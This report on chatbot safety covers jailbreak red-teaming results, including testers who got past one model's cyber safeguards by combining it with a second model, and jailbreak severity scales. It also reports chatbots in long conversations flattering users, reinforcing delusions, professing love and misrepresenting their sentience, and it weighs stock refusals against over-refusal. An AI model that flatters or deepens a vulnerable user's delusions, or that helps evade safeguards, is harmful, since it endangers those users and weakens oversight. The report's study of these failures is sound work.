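Both theorems are about filters that see only text, so they strengthen the case for training the model itself to refuse and for using probes that read its internal activity. They do not prove that either safeguard will work, and a business that rents a closed model has to rely on the model's owner for both.

Filters can still be useful even though a theorem of this kind shows that some harmful message will get past them. The theorem doesn't show how long anyone would take to find such a message or how many people would try. Rice's theorem also applies to antivirus software, which cannot recognise every malicious program but still stops a great many.

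Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for help with something harmful. After the first refusal, 900 give up. Another 90 stop after an evening of trying, nine more stop after a month, and one succeeds. The theorems are about the one who succeeds, but the filter has stopped the other 999. If all 1,000 wanted help with petty fraud, most people would call this filter a success.

The same filter looks much worse if the subject is a weapon that could kill thousands. One successful jailbreak might be a catastrophe, and the person who kept trying for longer than a month is probably more determined and skilled than the others. That person might also publish the method, and some of the 900 who gave up would then try again. Worst-case results matter most when a single failure could do the most damage and when a successful jailbreak is easy to share.

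The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that experts were taking longer to find them for certain models and kinds of request.

### How Fable 5.1 held up in outside tests

Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic hired outside testers to attack its cybersecurity safeguards. One company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and achieved none of its test goals with Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, the testers reached their goal by also using a second, less capable model.

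Those four sessions are the closest thing in these tests to harm that no single reply contains. Fable 5.1's filters had no access to what the second model would contribute, just as the family's filter had no access to what Ana already knew. Anthropic argues in its defence that the approaches were specific to each task, took a lot of manual work and relied on the second model for the critical steps. It also expects that less capable models would produce comparable results without Fable 5.1. If so, Fable 5.1 added little danger. But this is only an expectation, which could be tested by giving the same testers the same four tasks and only the weaker model.

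Two other companies had less success. 10a Labs tried more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could serve as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. By the rule of three, no successes on the 100 harmful questions is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3% for that attacker on similar questions. The attacker also produced no working attack on a separate set of 24 tasks.

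These are strong results for the filters, but they cover only cybersecurity, and 74 hours is short compared with the 1,736 that testers spent on the final version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker of AI risks and found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

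### Measuring how bad a jailbreak is

Someone can probably beat any filter, so knowing that one has been beaten is not very informative. It could mean that an expert spent three months getting a chatbot to repeat a textbook, or that a teenager can now copy a sentence from a forum and get the chatbot's help in attacking a hospital. After a reported jailbreak led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026, Anthropic complained that the industry had no consistent way to tell such cases apart. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

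The draft that Anthropic published in July scores a cybersecurity jailbreak on four measures.

| Measure | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | It adds nothing to existing tools | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task does it work on? | It works on a single weakness | It works on many |
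| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack? | A skilled user has to do much of the work | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the method? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person has reported it in confidence | It is already public |

The four scores together give a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means four, one critical jailbreak is as serious as 64 at level 1. Anthropic can raise the level if the scores seem to understate the danger, for example because it has no quick way to fix the problem, but cannot lower it.

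Capability gain comes first, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is always level 0, however easy it is to use. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could have found it. A jailbreak that produced the same answer today would be level 0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

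These four measures explain why the Trajectory Labs sessions did not alarm Anthropic more. By Anthropic's account, the approaches were narrow and laborious and may have added little to what weaker models could do, so they would score low on at least three of the four. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

A developer who thinks in these terms asks what it takes to break the safeguards and how much the attacker gains, rather than whether anyone can break them. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI security, has measured what it takes. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit ran 1,500 attacks, built from publicly documented techniques, against each of four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if the jailbreak worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

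| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | more than $14,200 |

All four companies have since released newer models, but the gap is large. A yes-or-no test would have separated these models into two groups without showing the more than fiftyfold difference in cost. The zeros do not prove that the stronger two are unbreakable, because FAR.AI used a basic set of known attacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

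FAR.AI's results also show a weakness in measuring an attacker's gain against what is already available. If one company's model will help anyone who spends $58, a jailbreak of a better-protected model may add little and so score low. That score is a reasonable estimate of the extra danger from that one jailbreak. But if every company judges its own failures against the most poorly protected rival, each can call its jailbreaks minor while the public is no safer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* similarly argues that everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest advanced models that attackers can reach.

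It would help if someone other than the developer did the scoring, or at least if all developers used the same scale. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a shared scale, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes as strikingly similar to Anthropic's. The Forum's scale rates each of four similar measures from 0 to 3 and also compares a jailbreak with the tools available at the time. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then. It stresses that a score of zero means ordinary security practices should be enough to deal with a jailbreak, not that the jailbreak is harmless.

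Both scales assume an attacker who wants a capability and will give something up to get it. They would be of little use for judging a chatbot that encourages a lonely person to stop seeing friends. That person has not tried to defeat any safeguard and gains no dangerous ability, so the jailbreak score would be zero no matter how much harm the conversation did.

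## Do the safeguards protect vulnerable people in long conversations?

A conversation with a chatbot can harm someone even if neither side writes anything that a filter should block. In *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe*, Frances (2026) interviews Monperrus, a professor of software technology in Stockholm, and Stenqvist, a software engineer. Both think that most of the danger lies in such cases, which they call "relational failures, not content failures". A chatbot can avoid every banned phrase and still agree with a user's paranoid beliefs, match the user's agitation or take the place of other people. Their example is a chatbot that tells someone with paranoid thoughts that it understands why they feel everyone is against them, a sentence that would be kind if said to someone whose colleagues had just been cruel.

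They also argue that harm often comes from drift. A chatbot may respond well to the first mention of suicidal thoughts, then gradually give way as the user objects to its safety messages.

Monperrus and Stenqvist's central claim could be right, but part of their criticism was already out of date. They said that AI companies did not test long conversations, but OpenAI had published results for long conversations four months earlier. They also said that companies relied on keyword filters, which developers had long since moved beyond. Monperrus and Stenqvist were also building a stress-testing service to sell to these companies, and clinicians had not yet checked whether its simulated patients were realistic.

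### What the conversations look like

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines chat logs shared by people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them. Every participant's chatbot had professed romantic love or strong friendship, and every one had misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Some participants devised rituals and coded messages to check that they were still talking to "their" chatbot in a new session.

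These logs fit the claim well, but the researchers did not compare them with logs from people who came to no harm, so the logs cannot show how much the professions of love contributed to the harm. A profession of love is also visible in a single reply, so a filter could catch it if the developer had decided it should.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examines 12 conversations with companion chatbots that contained signs of relational harm. In one, the user worried about how to support a boyfriend, and the chatbot encouraged the user to be caring but give him space. In another, the chatbot suggested that the user express his feelings directly and keep a journal. A sensible friend might have given the same advice. If these conversations did harm, it was through the users' growing reliance on the chatbots, and it isn't clear that rewriting the replies would have prevented it.

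A teenager quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) described using a chatbot almost every day "while giving up sleep, schoolwork, and contact with people". The study judges dependence more by what the chatbot displaces than by hours of use. A filter has no information about missed sleep unless the user mentions it.

Delusions can grow in a similar way, through agreement that looks harmless each time. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that their neighbours are spying on them, and assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree if this is true. Each agreement then doubles the odds, so ten agreements raise them from 1:99 to 1,024:99, a probability of about 91%. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the neighbours were spying, its agreement was not evidence that they were.

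*Affective AI Safety* (2026) cites a formal result that even a perfectly rational user can spiral into delusion with a flattering chatbot, and that neither warning users nor stopping the chatbot from inventing facts eliminates the problem. A chatbot can still mislead with true statements by picking only those that support the user's theory.

None of this establishes how often chatbots make people ill. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because researchers have not yet established that chatbots cause the condition. Someone in the early stages of mania may talk to a chatbot all night because of the mania. The chatbot could still make the mania worse, but researchers can't tell from a log of the conversation whether it did.

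### OpenAI's admission about long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI did not publish how often this happened or how many messages it took.

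The same statement describes a failure that involves no forbidden content. In its example, a user who has not slept for two nights says enthusiastically that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might miss the danger or treat the remark as play, and could reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity. The company wanted the model to explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and to recommend rest.

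But OpenAI also admitted to content failures, in which its filters let through some material they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less severe than it was. Monperrus and Stenqvist may be right that relational failures are more common, but these sources contain no count of both kinds.

### How many people are affected

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of crisis. It also compared the August version of GPT-5 with an updated October version, using more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. Clinicians separately compared the updated version with the older GPT-4o. The table combines these results and is based on the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported at the time.

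| Area | Users showing signs in a given week | Replies meeting OpenAI's policy, August model | The same, October model | Clinicians' estimate of the fall in undesired replies since GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07%, or about 560,000 people | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15%, or about 1.2 million | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15%, or about 1.2 million | 50% | 97% | 42% |

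The numbers of people are rough. Some users appear in more than one row, and OpenAI warns that the counts include some false positives. The figures also don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, since any product with 800 million users will have many who are suicidal. Still, if one in a thousand of those 1.2 million people received a dangerous reply in a given week, that would be 1,200 people.

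The August scores are the best evidence for Monperrus and Stenqvist. OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, but it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard safety tests only in October 2025. The August model did far better on self-harm, which OpenAI had worked on longest. The comparison is rough because OpenAI built each test around cases that its models handled badly, and some tests may have been harder than others.

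The October scores are evidence against the stronger claim that ordinary safety work cannot fix relational failures. OpenAI wrote down what a good reply to a delusional or dependent user looks like, trained the model on it, and raised both scores above 90% within two months.

It is less certain how much the replies improved. In the automatic tests, undesired replies about psychosis, mania and similar problems fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. Clinicians found a drop of 39%. They compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automatic tests compared it with the August model. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-4o was the worse of the two, so this difference should have made the clinicians' figure larger. The clinicians also rated different conversations, which may explain some of the gap. The automatic grader applied the same written policy that OpenAI had used in training, so the model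 may also have learned to meet that policy more fully than it meets clinicians' standards.

The clinicians also disagreed with one another, reaching the same verdict on a reply between 71% and 77% of the time. Two people who each rejected half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. A score of 97% therefore means that the model nearly always follows OpenAI's policy, but many competent clinicians would still object to some of the replies that follow it.

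OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its policy in ordinary use had become 65% less common in the first two areas and about 80% less common for emotional reliance. It also reported that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations.

### Memory across conversations

A later set of tests was much harder than the one behind that last figure, which had made the problem of long conversations look nearly solved. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. It does not give the starting rates, but ChatGPT must have given the intended response in at most two thirds of the suicide and self-harm tests before the update, since a higher rate could not rise by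 half without passing 100%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the limit is 50%.

Both this figure and the earlier 95% can be correct, because they come from different tests and different models.

The May update also dealt with warning signs spread over several chats. A separate model now writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can consult when a later request looks innocent on its own. If someone describes feeling hopeless on Monday and asks the question about sleeping tablets in a new chat on Thursday, the note lets the model connect the two. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses across separate conversations rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

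OpenAI tries to limit the notes' intrusion on privacy by keeping them for a short time and using them only for serious concerns. The notes can also be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could lead ChatGPT to treat a pharmacist as a patient in crisis without the pharmacist knowing why.

In May the system covered only self-harm and harm to others, not delusions or dependence, which are the harms most likely to build up over weeks.

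### Anthropic's results on suicide and eating disorders

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 did much worse over whole conversations than on single messages. Without a system prompt, it gave a harmless reply to 99.3% of single messages about suicide and self-harm. In longer exchanges with a simulated user, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of conversations.

| Claude model | Appropriate throughout, no system prompt | Appropriate throughout, on claude.ai |
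|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 100% |

If each reply failed independently 0.7% of the time, a conversation would need about 73 replies to have a 40% chance of at least one failure. Unless Anthropic's test conversations ran that long, something other than the number of replies made failure more likely. Drift may not be the whole explanation, because the simulated users were trying to steer the model and the grading rules for conversations differ from those for single messages.

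The system prompt again made a large difference. Fable 5.1 scored 94% on claude.ai, so about one conversation in seventeen still contained a failure. Judging by the margins of error, Anthropic probably ran fewer than 50 conversations. Fable 5.1 therefore failed in perhaps three, and Fable 5 could have a true failure rate of around 6% despite its perfect score. The tests also left out the filters that run in the finished product, which might have caught some of the bad replies. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, had mental health results comparable to those of Opus 5.

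A start-up that builds a wellness chatbot on the bare model with a careless system prompt may get results closer to those in the first column than those in the second.

Many of the failures Anthropic's reviewers described were in how the model related to the user. It sometimes validated a user's fears about seeking help and mildly amplified bad experiences with crisis services, in replies that also discouraged self-harm and pointed to human support. A therapist might reasonably acknowledge that a crisis line had let someone down, but the difficulty is doing so without making that person less likely to call again. The reviewers also saw improvements. Fable 5.1 asked more often whether the user was having suicidal thoughts, and it did not promise that calling a crisis line would never lead to contact with the emergency services.

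Anthropic publishes eating disorder scores only for single messages, and its experts assess longer conversations by reading them. They found that Anthropic's newer model was less likely to promise that it would always be available or to present itself as a confidant. But when users described restricting their food, it still tended to calculate calorie figures for them, usually to persuade them to eat more. It had also become more willing to comment on a user's health from pictures of their body, though the claude.ai system prompt reduced this. Because Anthropic publishes no score for whole conversations, outsiders cannot tell how common these faults are.

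### What to say instead of refusing

A developer worried about such failures could have the chatbot decline to discuss suicide at all. Some plaintiffs want something close to this. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that plaintiffs in seven lawsuits filed in California in November 2025 demanded that ChatGPT end conversations when users discuss self-harm and alert emergency contacts as soon as a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

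The demand to end these conversations is understandable because, if safeguards weaken as a conversation grows, ending it is the one measure that does not depend on the model's judgment, as Microsoft found with Bing chat. But it also cuts off someone who may have just told the truth about their feelings for the first time. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* points to clinical research in which patients benefited from talking about thoughts of suicide, self-harm or violence. A stock refusal ends that talk, can easily read as rejection, and leaves the person alone with the problem and perhaps less willing to raise it with anyone else.

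There is little direct evidence on stock refusals. The nearest comparison is another fixed message, the regular reminder that the user is talking to a machine. In The Independent's *One of the key ways that we protect people from AI* (2026), researchers argue that such reminders could worsen vulnerable people's distress. The reminders may not comfort someone who talks to a chatbot because they have nobody else.

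However, the study of chat logs also warns that dwelling on fantasies of suicide or violence may bring no benefit and could make things worse. So the chatbot has to keep talking with the user without simply going along with these fantasies.

Monperrus and Stenqvist describe how a well-trained therapist responds when someone says that nobody cares about them. The therapist accepts the feeling but questions the thought, perhaps by saying that the person sounds overwhelmed and asking what makes them feel that way. A badly designed chatbot accepts both, agreeing that nobody understands the person and adding that it is there for them. The chatbot's reply may well be more comforting, but repeated dozens of times, it can deepen the person's isolation.

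OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal replies. In one published example, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply takes the fear seriously but states plainly that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts, instead of refusing to discuss the belief. It offers a short exercise to calm the panic, suggests a doctor, a friend or a crisis line, and asks what feels most frightening. In another example, a user prefers talking to AI over real people. The reply thanks them, explains that it should add to human company and not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

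Even with good replies of this kind, a chatbot can only suggest that the person do something. A therapist can also notice that a patient has stopped washing, arrange another appointment or call a colleague. Developers have therefore begun to connect users with other people. OpenAI has announced that users will be able to name someone who is notified when the user may need additional support.

Protecting people from dependence can hurt those who are already dependent. When a developer changes or withdraws a model, some users grieve as they would for a person, according to *Affective AI Safety*, and safety measures can have the same effect. Teenagers in the study of companion chatbots felt that a model change had removed a particular partner, even though their account and history were intact. This is a reason to make such changes gradually and explain them, but a poor reason to leave a harmful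 model running, because more users would become attached to it.

### Teenagers

About 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use chatbots, and around 30% use them daily, according to Pew Research Center figures quoted in *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (McLaughlin, 2026). ChatGPT is by far the most popular.

Estimates of how many teenagers confide in chatbots differ widely. OpenAI says that 90% of its teenage users use ChatGPT only for learning, building skills or getting things done. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, reports that three in four teenagers use AI for companionship, which it defines to include emotional support. The second figure covers every kind of AI product, including companion apps, and might count a teenager who once asked for advice about a friend. Even if OpenAI's figure is right, the remaining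 10% of its teenage users would be a large number of children.

Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in 2025 and found that they had become much better at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm. But it judged them "fundamentally unsafe" for the full range of conditions that affect young people, such as anxiety, eating disorders and mania. About 20% of young people have been diagnosed with such a condition. OpenAI's August scores were also best for the most explicit danger. All four companies have replaced their models since then, so the verdict is more useful for deciding what to test now than for judging current products.

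Anthropic restricts claude.ai to adults, while OpenAI allows users from 13 with a parent's permission. OpenAI estimates which users are under 18 from how they use their accounts, and gives those accounts the teenage version of ChatGPT. In August 2025 it was also applying stronger blocking to people who used ChatGPT without logging in, about whom it had little information.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to teenagers. An age-prediction system that recognises 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for teenagers would miss 10 teenagers and misclassify 45 adults.

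| Account holder | Gets the teenage version | Gets the adult version |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Adults (900) | 45 | 855 |

A third of the people in the teenage version would be adults. They can correct the mistake, though some will resent having to prove their age to a chatbot company. The ten teenagers in the adult version have no reason to report the error and may be pleased with it. Complaints will therefore make the system look too strict, even if treating teenagers as adults is the more dangerous mistake. OpenAI chooses the teenage version in doubtful cases, which makes that mistake less common but misclassifies more adults.

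A correct age estimate does not help if ChatGPT's version for teenagers fails, so OpenAI also involves parents. It announced parental controls in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, a week after its August 2025 statement. Parents who use them can receive safety notifications about their child.

An alert has to pass several steps, and each can fail. The parent must have set up the controls, the system must recognise the danger, and the message must arrive while it can still make a difference. Suppose that half of parents use the controls, the system recognises 80% of crises, and 90% of its alerts arrive in time. Then only

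0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36%

of teenagers in crisis would have a parent who learned of it in time. These figures are also invented, but they show why better detection alone would achieve little. With perfect detection, the share would rise only to 45%.

False alarms can do harm here too. A teenager whose parents receive a mistaken alert about a short story may stop confiding in ChatGPT, or move to a chatbot that doesn't send alerts. For a child whose parents are the source of the distress, even a correct alert could be worse than none, so a single rule for when to notify parents will be wrong for some families.

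ChatGPT also reminds people to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI says that half of the teenagers who use it for conversation take a break when reminded, but this does not show whether those who ignore the reminder are the ones who are dependent on the chatbot.

### What the lawsuits allege

Families began suing OpenAI before most of these measures existed. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents then found his conversations with ChatGPT and sued. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) recounts their allegation that the chatbot, in which he had repeatedly confided, offered to help him draft a suicide note. If it did, the failure lay in what the chatbot said as well as in the relationship, because an output filter could in principle have recognised the offer from that one reply.

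The plaintiffs in the seven California suits of November 2025 accuse OpenAI of negligence, wrongful death, assisted suicide and selling a defective product, and argue that it released GPT-4o without adequate safety work. OpenAI now faces dozens of private suits over suicides, mental health crises and acts of violence, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), and a court has coordinated several of the mental health cases into a single proceeding in California.

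State governments followed in late 2025, when 42 attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, wrote to the major developers about "sycophantic and delusional" replies, meaning ones that flatter users or distort reality. They cited at least six deaths in which chatbots allegedly played a part. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, two months after its attorney general opened a criminal investigation into advice ChatGPT allegedly gave the suspect in a campus shooting.

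On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) lists Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice, coaches people to harm themselves and helps plan violence. They mainly claim that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by misleading the public about safety, and they also accuse it of creating a public nuisance. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that they also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's personal information without adequate safeguards.

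The states want financial penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works. According to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), they also want to ban OpenAI from developing AI that can improve itself, unless the company can ensure that such models share human values. This demand goes well beyond the harms described.

OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many competitors lack, and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model behaviour. A spokesman told McLaughlin that "no system can be perfect" and that the company would keep working with experts and with the states.

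The states have not yet proved their allegations in court. Proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death will be difficult, since many people who confide in a chatbot were already in danger. The consumer protection claims may be easier to prove. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes the core allegation as marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed vulnerable people to serious risks. Proving this depends largely on what OpenAI knew and what it told the public. Its August 2025 statement about long conversations could help either side, because the company disclosed the weakness, but only after ChatGPT had been in public use for nearly three years.

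## Who decides that a chatbot is safe enough to release?

The lawsuits against OpenAI ask courts to judge ChatGPT after people have come to harm, but someone also has to decide before each release which test results are good enough. Claude Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 94% of Anthropic's simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm on claude.ai, and Anthropic released it. No American law sets a minimum score for such a test, so developers in the country mostly set their own standards, within laws that require certain procedures and disclosures. The European Union also relies largely on procedures, while China has published minimum scores.

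### The developers' own rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as threats to human survival. One of its thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, the company promises filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, continued red-teaming, and rewards for people who find jailbreaks. The comparison with an older filter is the closest the policy comes to a pass mark for filters, and it doesn't include a minimum score.

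The policy also recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that its users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, and it cannot yet specify which tests would show whether it has done so. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose, the board and a trust that helps govern the company must also approve.

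Anthropic's earlier rules were firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones might take the lead. That may well be true, but Anthropic's standard now depends partly on how its competitors behave.

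OpenAI also ties release to dangerous capabilities. Its *Preparedness Framework* says the company will not release a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also sufficiently minimize them during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague" because it is unclear how much assurance would be enough.

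In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company would also soon revise the framework, and that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in September OpenAI halted the rollout of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

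Neither company's framework sets a pass mark for ordinary conversation. Anthropic leaves harms short of catastrophe to its usage policy and other research. A chatbot could encourage delusions in one in five conversations without reaching a threshold in either document, although both companies would presumably refuse to release such a chatbot.

### Setting the pass mark before the test

A company that decides what score is good enough after seeing the results will find it easy to approve the release. Suppose a new model scores 94% on conversations about suicide, its predecessor scored 100%, and the launch is due on Thursday. Someone points out that the margin of error is seven points. Someone else thinks the simulated users were unusually persistent, and a third person finds two cases in which the grader was too strict. All three may be right. But nobody would have looked for flaws in the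 test if the model had scored 100%, even though a lenient grader could have produced that score.

Choosing among tests after seeing the results has a similar effect. If a new model is no safer than the old one, it will still look better on about five of ten tests by chance, and the company can base its case on those. A rule made in advance can also keep a company from discounting evidence that isn't numerical. Before releasing the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI had to weigh its testers' unease against good scores, and it went with the scores.

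However, fixed rules can go out of date. Reviewing its first year under its policy, Anthropic (2026) found that it had replaced some of the policy's tests with ones it thought better. Its tests in another area could not establish the safety buffer the policy described. By February 2026, the company found that ruling out one dangerous capability took more subjective judgement than it liked.

Those difficulties mostly concern new capabilities, which nobody has measured before. People's conversations about suicide or eating disorders change much less from one model to the next. A developer could therefore announce the minimum score, the number of test conversations and the grading rules before testing begins. If it released a model that scored below the minimum, it could publish its reasons, and outsiders would at least know that it had made an exception.

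### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company was holding models back. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

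Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company had postponed launches because its safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says the pause covers "some" frontier models and will last until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, a separate decision that CEO Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted.

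The pause is good evidence that a developer will sometimes let weak filters stop a release even when waiting is expensive. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", and Anthropic had sold shares to the public eleven days earlier. But none of these reports gives a score that would end the pause, so when it ends, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the filters have improved enough or the company has grown tired of waiting. Because the pause concerns people who misuse a model, it is also weak evidence of what Anthropic would do with a new model that resisted criminals well but made lonely people more dependent.

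### China's minimum scores

China's rules come from a national standards committee, TC260. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024) lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include subverting state power, harming the country's image and promoting terrorism. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and the rest cover commercial violations, people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

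A company tests its model on three question banks, which it compiles itself and should update every month. The first contains at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The second contains at least 500 that the model should refuse, and the third at least 500 that it should answer. The third must cover China's political system, history, culture and national heroes, as well as subjects such as gender and health. Avoiding whole subjects, as Microsoft's Zo did, therefore would not let a chatbot pass.

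| Test | Questions drawn at random | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Are the model's replies free of the 31 risks? | At least 1,000 for each method of checking | At least 90% of replies |
| Does it refuse what it should refuse? | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should answer? | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third test is the most unusual because it limits how often a chatbot can refuse harmless requests. A chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on the second test but fail the third.

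The national standard that followed, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) keeps all the figures in the table, with the 90% still in the main text but the two refusal rates now in an appendix labelled "for reference". On refusals, the main text requires only that the model refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously solicit illegal or unhealthy content, and answer all others.

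The 2024 document also required providers to take measures, such as suspending service, when a user entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. Under the 2025 standard, each provider can choose its own limit, as long as it tells users. This is probably an improvement, since the same users tend to trigger false alarms repeatedly.

Both documents cover filters as well as refusals, but they treat them differently. Providers must check what users write, using keywords, classifiers or other means, and the documents set no minimum accuracy for these checks. The 90% threshold applies to the model's original output, before any other processing. An output filter therefore cannot help a model pass, and a pass is not evidence that the filters in the finished product work.

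Under the 2024 document, a provider can assess itself or hire someone else to do it, and it submits the report when it files its service with the authorities. A self-assessment must be signed by the company's legal representative and the people responsible for safety and legal matters. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who translated the 2025 standard into English, think it is unclear how enforceable its stricter measures are, because competition among Chinese developers is fierce.

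### What 300 questions can show

A model passes the second test if it answers no more than 15 of the 300 questions that it should refuse. The table gives its chance of passing if the questions are independent.

| True refusal rate on such questions | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 97% | 98% |
| 95% | 57% |
| 93% | 10% |
| 90% | 0.1% |

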